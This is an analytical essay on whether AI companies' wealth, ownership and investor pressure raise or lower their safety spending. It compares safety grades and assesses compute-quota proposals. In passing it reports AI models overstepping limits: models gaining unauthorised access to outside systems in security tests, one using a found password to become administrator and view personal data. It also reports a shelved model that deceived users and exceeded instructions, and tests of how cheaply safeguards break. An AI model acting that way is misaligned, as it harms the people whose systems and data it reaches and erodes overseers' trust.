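High share prices make it cheap to raise money for safety. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could raise $1 billion by selling less than 0.07% of its equity. A boom therefore pushes the shadow price of cash towards zero at any company whose shares investors want.

The same prices raise the cost of waiting. Suppose Halden is worth $100 billion, all of it for profits that investors expect in later years, and they want a return of 10% a year. Delaying all of those profits by 90 days would lower Halden's value by about 2.4%, or $2.4 billion. If tests run during the delay would remove a 10% chance of an accident costing Halden $40 billion in lawsuits, they would save an expected $4 billion. That is more than the delay costs, so Halden waits.

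Now a boom triples Halden's value to $300 billion. The delay costs $7.1 billion while the tests still save $4 billion, so a manager who thinks only of the share price releases the model untested. Halden has far more financial slack than before but is less safe. If an accident would instead destroy 40% of Halden's value, however large, the tests would be worth $12 billion after the boom and Halden would still delay the release. A boom is therefore most dangerous when the company mainly fears losing a fixed sum, such as a fine or a court award.

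The example exaggerates the cost of a delay, because older models keep selling. But investors expect a great deal. Mowshowitz reported that when Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, its estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4%. That is $60 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. He thought the fall was small only because people already knew about the company's troubles.

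Anthropic's first day of trading shows how uncertain its value is. The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, still 17% above the listing price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). With 18 billion shares, the fall from the opening price reduced the company's value by about $260 billion, more than all the cash Anthropic has. The investment bank Needham started its coverage that day with a target of $150 a share (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). With expectations that high, Anthropic could grow faster than almost any other company of its size and still disappoint its shareholders.

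Investors have also reacted to other companies' spending of tens of billions of dollars on data centres. Meta's shares fell 7%, and Oracle's bonds yielded 6.9%. A billion dollars for safety research is too small to cause such a reaction, so investors are more likely to harm safety by punishing delays than by objecting to the safety budget.

In Mills (2026), *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, industry insiders said it may be impossible to reconcile the race for AI supremacy with safety. The article cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend over $7 trillion on scaling AI in five years, and argues that labs can profit from this spending only by outpacing competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, doubted that anyone could scale AI safely, but Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, thought people could work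 out how.

The article quotes no investor by name, so it shows how insiders see investors' incentives, not what investors asked for. Some investors hesitated to fund OpenAI that autumn, but none of their reported complaints was that the company was too careful, even though it had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Who can overrule the shareholders?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Gadinis says Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders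 by turning him down, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

The law doesn't tell them how much weight to give each one, though. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit gets expensive. Few precedents exist because the other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller. Delaware law also requires Anthropic to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects, but its disclosures so far describe effort and not results, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026).

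Anthropic's second protection is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees who have no financial stake in how they vote. Through a special share, the trust generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. The details make this power weaker than it sounds:

| Board seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
| Three | Other shareholders, among whom the founders have 50.1% of the votes |
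| One | The trust nominates, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must agree |

The trustees can therefore be sure of only three of the seven seats. Gadinis pointed out that they can't make everyday decisions. If they disagree with the managers, they have to remove directors, and they may not be able to remove a majority. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and the trust will really run Anthropic only once enough founders have left.

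Decisions about releasing a model rest mainly with managers. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough, as Sharma describes. The policy requires approval from both the board and the trust only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to risks other companies are already creating. To sue to enforce the trust agreement, an outside shareholder who thought the trust was failing in its duty would need to have held at least 10% of a large class of voting shares for a year, and to keep them throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's valuation, such a stake could cost more than $100 billion.

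In most cases, Anthropic's founders decide how much profit to give up for safety. Shareholders can't vote them out for delaying a model, and the trust can object to an early release but may not be able to stop it.

Founders also control Alphabet and Meta, through shares that carry extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg could keep building data centres after investors sold Meta's shares, because they couldn't replace him. Founder control protects whatever the founder cares about, which may be safety or growth. Jensen warned that managers with spare cash tend to spend it on growth. He would expect founders who can't be removed to do so more freely.

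OpenAI is a public benefit corporation too, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints its directors. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation owns a large stake in the company, which it can use to pay for charitable work. A delay that lowered OpenAI's value would therefore leave the foundation with less to give away.

### Why control is not enough

These arrangements stop shareholders from removing managers, but they can't make anybody buy new shares. Suppose Halden's founders have all the votes, six months of cash and a model that needs another three months of tests. Investors can't order the founders to release it, but they can refuse to invest more until it is out, and founders who can't pay their staff will probably give in.

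The two kinds of protection don't always go together.

| Company | Can outside shareholders replace the board? | Does it need investors' money? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Not for about two years, even with no revenue |
| OpenAI | No | Yes, by about 2028 on its own forecasts |
| Alphabet and Meta | Not against the founders' wishes | Only to keep building at the present pace |
| Microsoft | Yes | No |

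OpenAI's managers are safe from a shareholder revolt but will have to please investors within two years to raise more money. Microsoft's managers could face a revolt but don't need to raise money. Anthropic's managers are currently protected from both pressures, but if growth stops, the company's spending on compute will gradually use up the cash that protects it from having to raise more.

Even a company with control and cash has some reason to worry about its share price, because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. Dina reported that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. If delaying a model halved the price, a researcher with $10 million of shares would lose $5 million and might listen to an offer from a rival. Anthropic could make up the loss with higher salaries or more shares, but its employees, including those who test the model,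 would still have a financial reason to hope that it came out on time.

### Two readings of Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus has 69,800 words of risk factors, which tell investors what could go wrong before they buy. That is about 30% of the document. Meta's had 15,600 words of risk factors when it went public. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models are getting better at evading oversight, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. It also says that safety assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access to a model or withhold it.

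On one reading, Anthropic is telling investors plainly that it may put safety before profit, so anyone who bought shares after reading this has little reason to complain when it does. The warnings also give the company a legal defence, since shareholders find it harder to sue over a loss the company warned them about.

Mowshowitz read the same prospectus and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his view, it wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. The prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment failures as ordinary technical problems. He also inferred that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The business plan, as he read it, depends on using AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals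 if it doesn't succeed at this.

Both readings can be right, because the prospectus allows Anthropic to put safety first but doesn't commit it to doing so. Ortutay reports that experts think the prospectus gives the company wide leeway to judge its own success. The length of the warnings is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do, because lawyers have good reason to list every danger whether or not managers intend to act on it. Chakravorti adds that the document includes harm to outsiders only where it might become a cost to Anthropic.

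If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic is more willing to pay for safety than it admits, the reassuring tone of its prospectus could hurt its shares later. Investors who expect an ordinary company will be surprised by an expensive delay, and the shares will fall further than if the prospectus had been blunter. A statement such as "we expect to hold back at least one major model in the next five years" might have lowered the listing price a little, but it would have left Anthropic freer to keep its word.

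### Could investors demand more safety?

Investors lose money when a company has accidents, so some of them may want it to spend more on safety. Two injury studies cited in *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* are consistent with this. Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018) found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow. Christensen and colleagues (2017) found that injuries at mines fell significantly after regulators made the owners include safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so showing them to investors was apparently enough to make managers act.

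This seems to contradict Caskey and Ozel, who found that analysts' forecasts are associated with more injuries. But analysts can have both effects. Their attention makes a poor safety record harder to hide, while their forecasts give managers a reason to cut corners when a quarter's profits are slightly too low. Which effect is stronger at an AI company probably depends on what the company has to publish. Mines had to report injuries, which investors can compare from year to year. AI companies have no equivalent figure, though Gadinis expects much more information to come out once they list, because so many people will be asking questions.

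Anthropic's shareholders have reason to ask about safety, because the company disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. A worse incident could bring lawsuits and new regulation. Insurance might not cover the costs, since Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

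Before Anthropic's listing, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that a premium valuation for the company would mean the market prefers safety to speed. At its first closing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion, or 26 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. OpenAI was asking investors for a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualised revenue. The multiples are close even though Anthropic was near breaking even and OpenAI was losing billions, so there is little sign here that investors put a high value on Anthropic's reputation for safety. The comparison is crude, because the two companies count revenue differently and OpenAI was struggling to find buyers at its price.

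Investors who own small stakes in many companies, such as pension funds, have the most to gain from safety. In the earlier model, an accident costs Halden $100 billion and outsiders $900 billion, and Halden's shareholders want it to spend $3.2 billion on safety. If $300 billion of the outsiders' losses fell on other listed companies, a fund that owned 1% of Halden and 1% of each of those companies would bear 1% of $400 billion in losses. It would want Halden to spend $6.0 billion, which is almost twice what an investor who owned only Halden would choose but still less than the $7.8 billion that would be best for society.

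A fund that wanted more safety could press for it at Microsoft, where shareholders elect the board. At Anthropic, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes and would outvote it, as they would a hedge fund that wanted models released sooner.

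## Have richer AI companies done more for safety?

As far as outsiders can tell, richer AI companies have not consistently done more for safety than poorer ones. Companies do not publish their safety budgets, so any comparison has to rely on what they disclose, how much outside testing they allow and how their models behave. The table compares the finances described earlier with grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the grades in July, using evidence collected up to 3 June.

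| Company | Finances in late 2026 | Index grade and score | Published safety framework | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Close to breaking even, about $240 billion in cash | C+ (2.66) | Yes, plus risk reports every three to six months | No independent audit by June, but extensive access for METR in October |
| OpenAI | Burning about $14 billion a quarter, over $100 billion in cash | C (2.28) | Yes | Strong, but completed only after a period of broad internal use |
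| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Very profitable, negative free cash flow | C (2.01) | Yes | Paid outside testers, no formal audit |
| Meta | Profitable, free cash flow just below zero | D+ (1.32) | Yes | More outside tests than before, no audit of its framework |
| Microsoft | Profitable, with cash left after capital spending | Not graded | Yes | Not covered by the index |
| Z.ai (China) | Small, listed in January 2026 while losing money | D− (0.88) | No | Little disclosed |
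| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Part of a large e-commerce group | D− (0.87) | No | Little disclosed |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 | F (0.65) | Yes | No audit or oversight body |

The Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral also failed, scoring 0.47 and 0.33. The three AI units backed by a large older business (at Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba) average 1.4, while the five standalone companies average 1.3. Scores vary far more within each group than between the groups. Including xAI, which moved from one group to the other in February, would lower either average to 1.2.

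Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are the best pair to compare because they operate under the same government. Alibaba could afford a much larger safety effort than Z.ai, but their scores are almost identical.

Among the standalone companies, Anthropic and OpenAI have raised by far the most money and score far above the rest on the index, which supports the affordability argument. But the index's reviewers thought that Mistral's leaders played down the risks of frontier AI and that Z.ai left the subject to the Chinese government. More cash wouldn't necessarily change either attitude.

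### How the index works

Seven experts, most of them academics, reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Reviewers gave each company one letter grade in each domain they covered, and each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators. The institute turned the letters into numbers (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains. It seems to round down, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the main table, though it is listed as a C+ in one place in the text.

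Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own publications and from a survey that five of the nine answered. The institute can't verify the companies' claims, and it acknowledges that it often can't tell poor safety work from poor disclosure. Going by the letter grades, though, leaving out the information-sharing domain changes the ranking only by swapping Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

The Future of Life Institute isn't a neutral observer either. In its summary of the index, it says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies that might otherwise put profit first (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety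 Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

The larger problem with using these grades to study the effect of money is that companies can earn good ones without spending much. Publishing a whistleblower policy or a chatbot's standing instructions costs almost nothing, so even a poor company could score well on these points. Other indicators require more money, and on those the richest companies did no better than the rest. None of the nine had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the index assessed. In such a trial, researchers measure how much better people get at a dangerous task when they have an AI model, compared with a group that has none. The cost would be trivial for Alphabet, so a lack of money can't explain why it didn't run one.

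Tests of the models avoid some of these problems. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI held, while those of Google and xAI were cheap to break. Google's parent had more cash than any of the others but one of the two weakest results. The test covered only one kind of safeguard on one model from each company, but resistance to misuse is one of the things safety spending is meant to buy.

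Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that models also differ widely in safety when they work as autonomous agents, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download, do worst. Many of the poorer developers release open-weight models, so it is hard to separate the effects of having less money from those of openness.

### Did grades rise when money arrived?

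As with the American workplaces, it is fairer to compare each company with its own past. The previous edition of the index came out in December 2025, and several companies' access to money changed considerably over the next six months.

| Company | Change in its finances | December 2025 grade | July 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raised $30 billion and began to take in more cash than it spent | C+ | C+ |
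| OpenAI | Investors committed $122 billion | C+ | C |
| xAI | Became part of SpaceX | D | F |
| Z.ai | Sold shares on the stock market | D | D− |
| Alphabet | Capital spending overtook operating cash flow | C | C |
| Meta | Capital spending rose, squeezing free cash flow | D | D+ |

All four companies that gained money kept the same grade or got a worse one, and the only company that improved had shrinking spare cash. The affordability argument implies the opposite, but this is weak evidence against it because money takes time to produce results and most of these changes are tiny. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on military use and major safety incidents, which could lower a company's grade without any change in its safety work.

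xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh, which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported, is too large to dismiss so easily. xAI didn't return the survey, for the first time since the index began, and reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. A team of 50 people would cost SpaceX very little.

Regulation may explain Meta's improvement better than its finances do. Meta was one of five companies that published fuller safety frameworks as deadlines approached under new American and European laws. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed a lack of regulation when companies did badly in the December edition (Fortune, 2025).

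### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI was losing money, but Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in it that January, which news reports put at $10 billion.

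The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken a back seat to products. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

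Chips were probably scarcer than cash. Two months before the promise, Sam Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI was so short of chips that it would be better off if people used its products less. A richer OpenAI might have reserved more chips in advance, so money mattered too, but managers still chose how to divide the chips they had.

Keeping the promise would also have taken a shrinking share of OpenAI's compute, because the promise covered a fixed amount and OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year. If its compute grew at that rate, a fifth of its mid-2023 compute would have been only 0.7% of the total three years later. OpenAI abandoned the promise while that share was falling and investors were eager to give it more money.

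### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out safety measures that would have to be ready before its models reached each new level of danger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if those measures weren't ready. The wording was softer than some later summaries suggest. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to temporarily stop training if its safety procedures fell behind.

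Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning one that could pack two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into a single year, in two situations:

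- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

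If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort, but not necessarily to delay. The policy therefore does not commit Anthropic to waiting in a close race if even one rival is careless, which is the case that worries people most.

Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round less than two weeks earlier, so it had little reason to claim a shortage of money, though it still expected to burn cash that year. The reason it gave was a collective action problem rather than a lack of funds. If a careful developer stopped alone, it argued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, the company also cited "heightened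 competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

These reasons fit the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, but they are also convenient for a company that has just promised investors rapid growth. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that many now expected it to make some effort on safety without disturbing its business plans much.

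Anthropic did give up revenue for its principles around the same time. According to the index, it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost a contract as a result. The contract was worth up to $200 million, a smaller and more predictable loss than a pause of uncertain length, which could cost many billions.

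Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, and in July the index's reviewers were still urging it to reverse the change. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their own commitments to pause. Some of these companies had enormous profits and others enormous losses, so their finances can't easily explain why they all moved in the same direction, but they all faced the same competitors.

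### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had become more persistent in finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

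OpenAI shelved the model even though it was burning cash heavily and looking for new investors. It had also paused some work in August, while Anthropic, which was in better financial shape, carried on. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra in September probably cost OpenAI less than it seems. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before. Customers therefore had new products to buy. Many businesses would also have disliked an agent that deceived them and exceeded its instructions, so holding it back protected OpenAI's sales as well as the public.

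Politics may also have played a part, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and the industry was under pressure to slow down. The episode shows that a company with heavy losses can hold back a model when it has over $100 billion in the bank, but not whether OpenAI would have done the same with $5 billion.

### Cuts at Microsoft and Meta

Companies with plenty of money made some of the best-known cuts to safety-related teams. These teams mostly worked on bias, privacy and harm to users, but managers could cut teams that work on catastrophic risks for similar reasons.

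Microsoft had an ethics and society team that helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. In March 2023, the newsletter *Platformer* reported that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, and that Microsoft had since laid off the rest. The layoffs were part of a round of 10,000 that Microsoft announced in January 2023, days before announcing its investment in OpenAI. Microsoft made a profit of more than $72 billion in both its 2022 and 2023 financial years.

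*Platformer* also obtained a recording of the 2022 reorganisation meeting, in which a Microsoft vice-president told the team that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. This is close to a pure case of the pressure argument, because Microsoft had the money and was in a hurry.

Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI and later reported that the number of people working on responsible AI across the company grew from 350 to over 400 in the second half of 2023. Not all of them worked on it full time. In 2025, Microsoft published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. The index doesn't cover Microsoft, so there is no comparable grade for what it has done since.

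Meta broke up one responsibility team when the company's cash flow was weak and another when it was strong. In September 2022, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in new products. Meta's free cash flow was $173 million that quarter, down from about $9.5 billion a year earlier, although it still had over $40 billion in cash and securities. In November 2023, *The Information* reported that Meta had split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI products. Meta's free cash flow that year was $43 billion.

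A lack of cash might help to explain the decision in 2022, when Meta was cutting costs across the company, but it can't explain the one in 2023. Meta said it would continue to support responsible AI, and staff who move to a product team may still do safety work. But they then answer to managers whose main job is to launch products.

Meta has since published a safety framework and offered rewards to outsiders who find flaws that could lead to catastrophe. It still scored an F for existential safety, and the index's reviewers criticised it for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging the company.

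### What can the comparison rule out?

Money doesn't guarantee a strong safety effort, since Meta did not keep its safety teams and Google's safeguards held less well than OpenAI's. Profits aren't necessary either, since OpenAI has earned better safety grades than Alphabet while making some of the largest losses in the industry. A lack of cash was not the main reason for any of the broken or weakened promises described here, except perhaps Meta's cut in 2022. At OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026, the likelier reasons were scarce chips and close competition.

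The comparison can't rule out an effect as modest as the one found in American workplaces, because the index covers only nine companies. With so few, the correlation between wealth and safety would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which means wealth would have to account for nearly half of the variation in their grades.

Richer and poorer AI companies also differ in other ways that could affect their safety work. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, and their reputation for caution may have helped them win the customers who made the company rich. The poorest developers in the index are in China and France, where the rules and the public debate are different. There are too few companies to separate the effect of money from the effects of these other differences.

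The comparison also includes no frontier developer that was about to run out of money, the kind of company where a shortage should matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all burned cash, but each could find investors or a parent company willing to provide more. The nearest example is Stability AI, a maker of image generators that reportedly struggled to pay its cloud bills in early 2024, but it was not a frontier lab as defined here. OpenAI may become the first such case if investors turn away before its cash runs out.

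## Can safety budgets be made independent of a company's finances?

Safety budgets can be made only partly independent of a company's finances. A rule can stop a company from cutting safety first when money runs short, but the company still needs enough money to pay for the work. Most current proposals either reserve compute for safety or limit the research that competes with safety work. The nuclear industry instead puts money aside years before anyone needs it.

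A company's own promise protects its safety budget only weakly. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute over four years, so it could technically have kept the pledge while leaving nearly all of that compute until the final year.

### A quarter of compute for safety

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes a quota that starts at a set level of capability. Companies would devote 25% of their compute to safety by the time their models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and a larger share after that. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. An AI that outdoes top experts would score about 210, on one forecast that ptd cites. Others have asked for more. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

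Anthropic could afford the quota. A quarter of its compute spending would be about $2.5 billion every three months, which is 1% of its cash, though at least four times what it probably spends on safety compute now.

Both numbers in the proposal come from a comparison with nuclear power. According to ptd, safety accounts for at least 20–30% of the capital cost of many nuclear plants, and 25% is the midpoint. The threshold of 205 seems to come from comparing the damage done by two disasters. ptd estimates $700 billion for Chernobyl and $3–6 billion for the worst AI-enabled attack so far, a 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. ptd also assumes that danger doubles with every five points, but admits this is heavily simplified. On that assumption, going from 169 to 205 multiplies the danger by almost 150, which turns $3–6 billion into roughly $440–880 billion.

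The comparison with nuclear power shows that a dangerous industry can bear a large safety cost, but it is a poor reason to choose 25%. One of the two sources for the nuclear figure summarizes reactor makers' own answers to questions. More importantly, regulators set safety standards for the plant, not the share of the budget that builders must spend to meet them. If a plant costs $8 billion and $2 billion of that is for safety, the share is 25%. If delays and interest raise the total to $12 billion, the share drops to 17%, but the plant is just as safe.

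The owner of a nuclear plant also pays for much of its safety before it opens, and the containment building still holds in radiation if the owner later runs short of money. But AI safety research has to continue with every new model, so a company can cut it at any time.

A compute quota would only partly protect safety work in a funding crisis. Suppose Halden, the invented AI company, has 100,000 chips and must use 25% of them, or 25,000, for safety. If it loses its investors and gives up 40,000 chips, the quota falls to 15,000. Halden could also meet the quota while laying off the researchers who know how to use those chips, because the quota doesn't cover salaries.

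### A cap on capability research

Larsen and Dean would limit capability research directly and let companies divide the remaining compute. In their example, capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. Customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for safety and other research that doesn't advance capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They doubt a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

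The scheme starts with a log of every job on the company's machines. Larsen and Dean want each entry to record who ran the job, on which chips and for how long. Entries for research also include the code and data. Entries for work done by a finished model include which model it was, how much text it processed and whether the output will help train another model. The company converts the different chips to a common unit and estimates how many stood idle.

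AI systems and people then sort the jobs. Anything that improves capabilities at all counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects it did not class as capability research. It picks these projects at random, favoring larger ones, and an outside auditor checks the results.

Larsen and Dean don't think this basic version would withstand a company determined to cheat. They worry most about compute used outside the logged systems and capability research labeled as something else. They argue that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure.

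An error of that size matters much more for a small quota than for a large cut. If the error amounts to 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap on capability research might really be using 21%, which is still far below 64%. But a company that reported 6% for safety might be spending nothing on it. Auditors could therefore enforce a cap on capability research more reliably than a modest minimum for safety.

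Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research needs audits like these, even if the limit isn't on compute, because a company could otherwise break it on unmonitored machines. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends capping the total compute a company uses for research. Auditors would then not need to separate safety research from capabilities research, but safety teams would have to compete for a share of a smaller total.

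A cap also strains a company's finances less than a quota, at least at first. Anthropic made almost $7 in sales for every dollar it spent on compute for customers in the first half of 2026, so a capped company with customers waiting could bring in more cash than before. The strain comes later, when its next model is late. In a slump, the company might not find customers for the extra machines.

### Who should give up the compute?

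Gan asks whether compute for safety research should come from the share used for customers or the share used for capability research. The model covers one lab over the 18 months it takes to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts. The lab's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

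Three assumptions do most of the work:

- Capability research slows by less than its compute. Halving its share cuts its pace by about 30% and delays the end of the 18 months by 4.1 months.
- Half of what the lab learns about safety needs no compute of its own, because the lab also learns by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. If s is that share, the lab learns at ½ + ½√(s/5%) times its normal speed, so nearly tripling the share to 14.8% speeds up learning by only 36%.
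- Safety knowledge reduces all later danger by the same proportion, so it is worth most when it comes early.

A regulator then picks the division of compute that makes catastrophe least likely, within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months, equal to about two months of average service. No capability advance may be delayed by more than 12 months, because a rival could overtake the lab. The table shows the results if all the extra safety compute comes from customers.

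| Policy | Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant higher share | 14.8% | 58% |
| One change, 30% of the way to the final capability | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% |
| Gradual reduction in twelve steps | Over a third, falling to 5% by halfway | 51% |

If the probability at full speed is 25%, the gradual policy cuts it to 14%. In both versions, the policy removes almost half of the cumulative danger over the 18 months.

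These percentages come from a calibrated model. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also interpreted a judgement in that example as meaning that a 12-month pause would cut the probability to 40%, and set the productivity of safety research to match. Because the model assumes that safety research works, it can't provide evidence that it does. The model is more useful for comparing policies under the same assumptions, and it suggests that early safety work is worth much more than the same sacrifice spread evenly over time.

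Taking compute for safety from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research if customers can use more than 63.5% of all the lab's compute once it has reached its goal and no longer needs any for capability research. Taking it from research would delay that goal, and customers would lose more from the delay than from giving up some service now. Otherwise, the lab should take some compute from capability research too.

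The answer also depends on how the lab already divides its compute. If capability research takes more than 64%, slowing it does little enough harm that research is the better place to take compute from, regardless of what customers can use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. This suggests taking compute from research, though the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models.

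The model leaves out prices, cash and investors, so it doesn't capture how a lab's finances could make the best policy hard to carry out. Under the policy with one change, customers' share of the chips drops from 45% to 24% at the start. Halden would have to take away almost half of its customers' chips, and its revenue comes from those customers, so a lab short of cash would be the least able to do it.

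### A waiting period for everyone

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law that would regulate what companies do without setting how much they spend. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside them. The law would also control the pace of frontier AI development in general and limit how fast AI can improve itself. To limit self-improvement, Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

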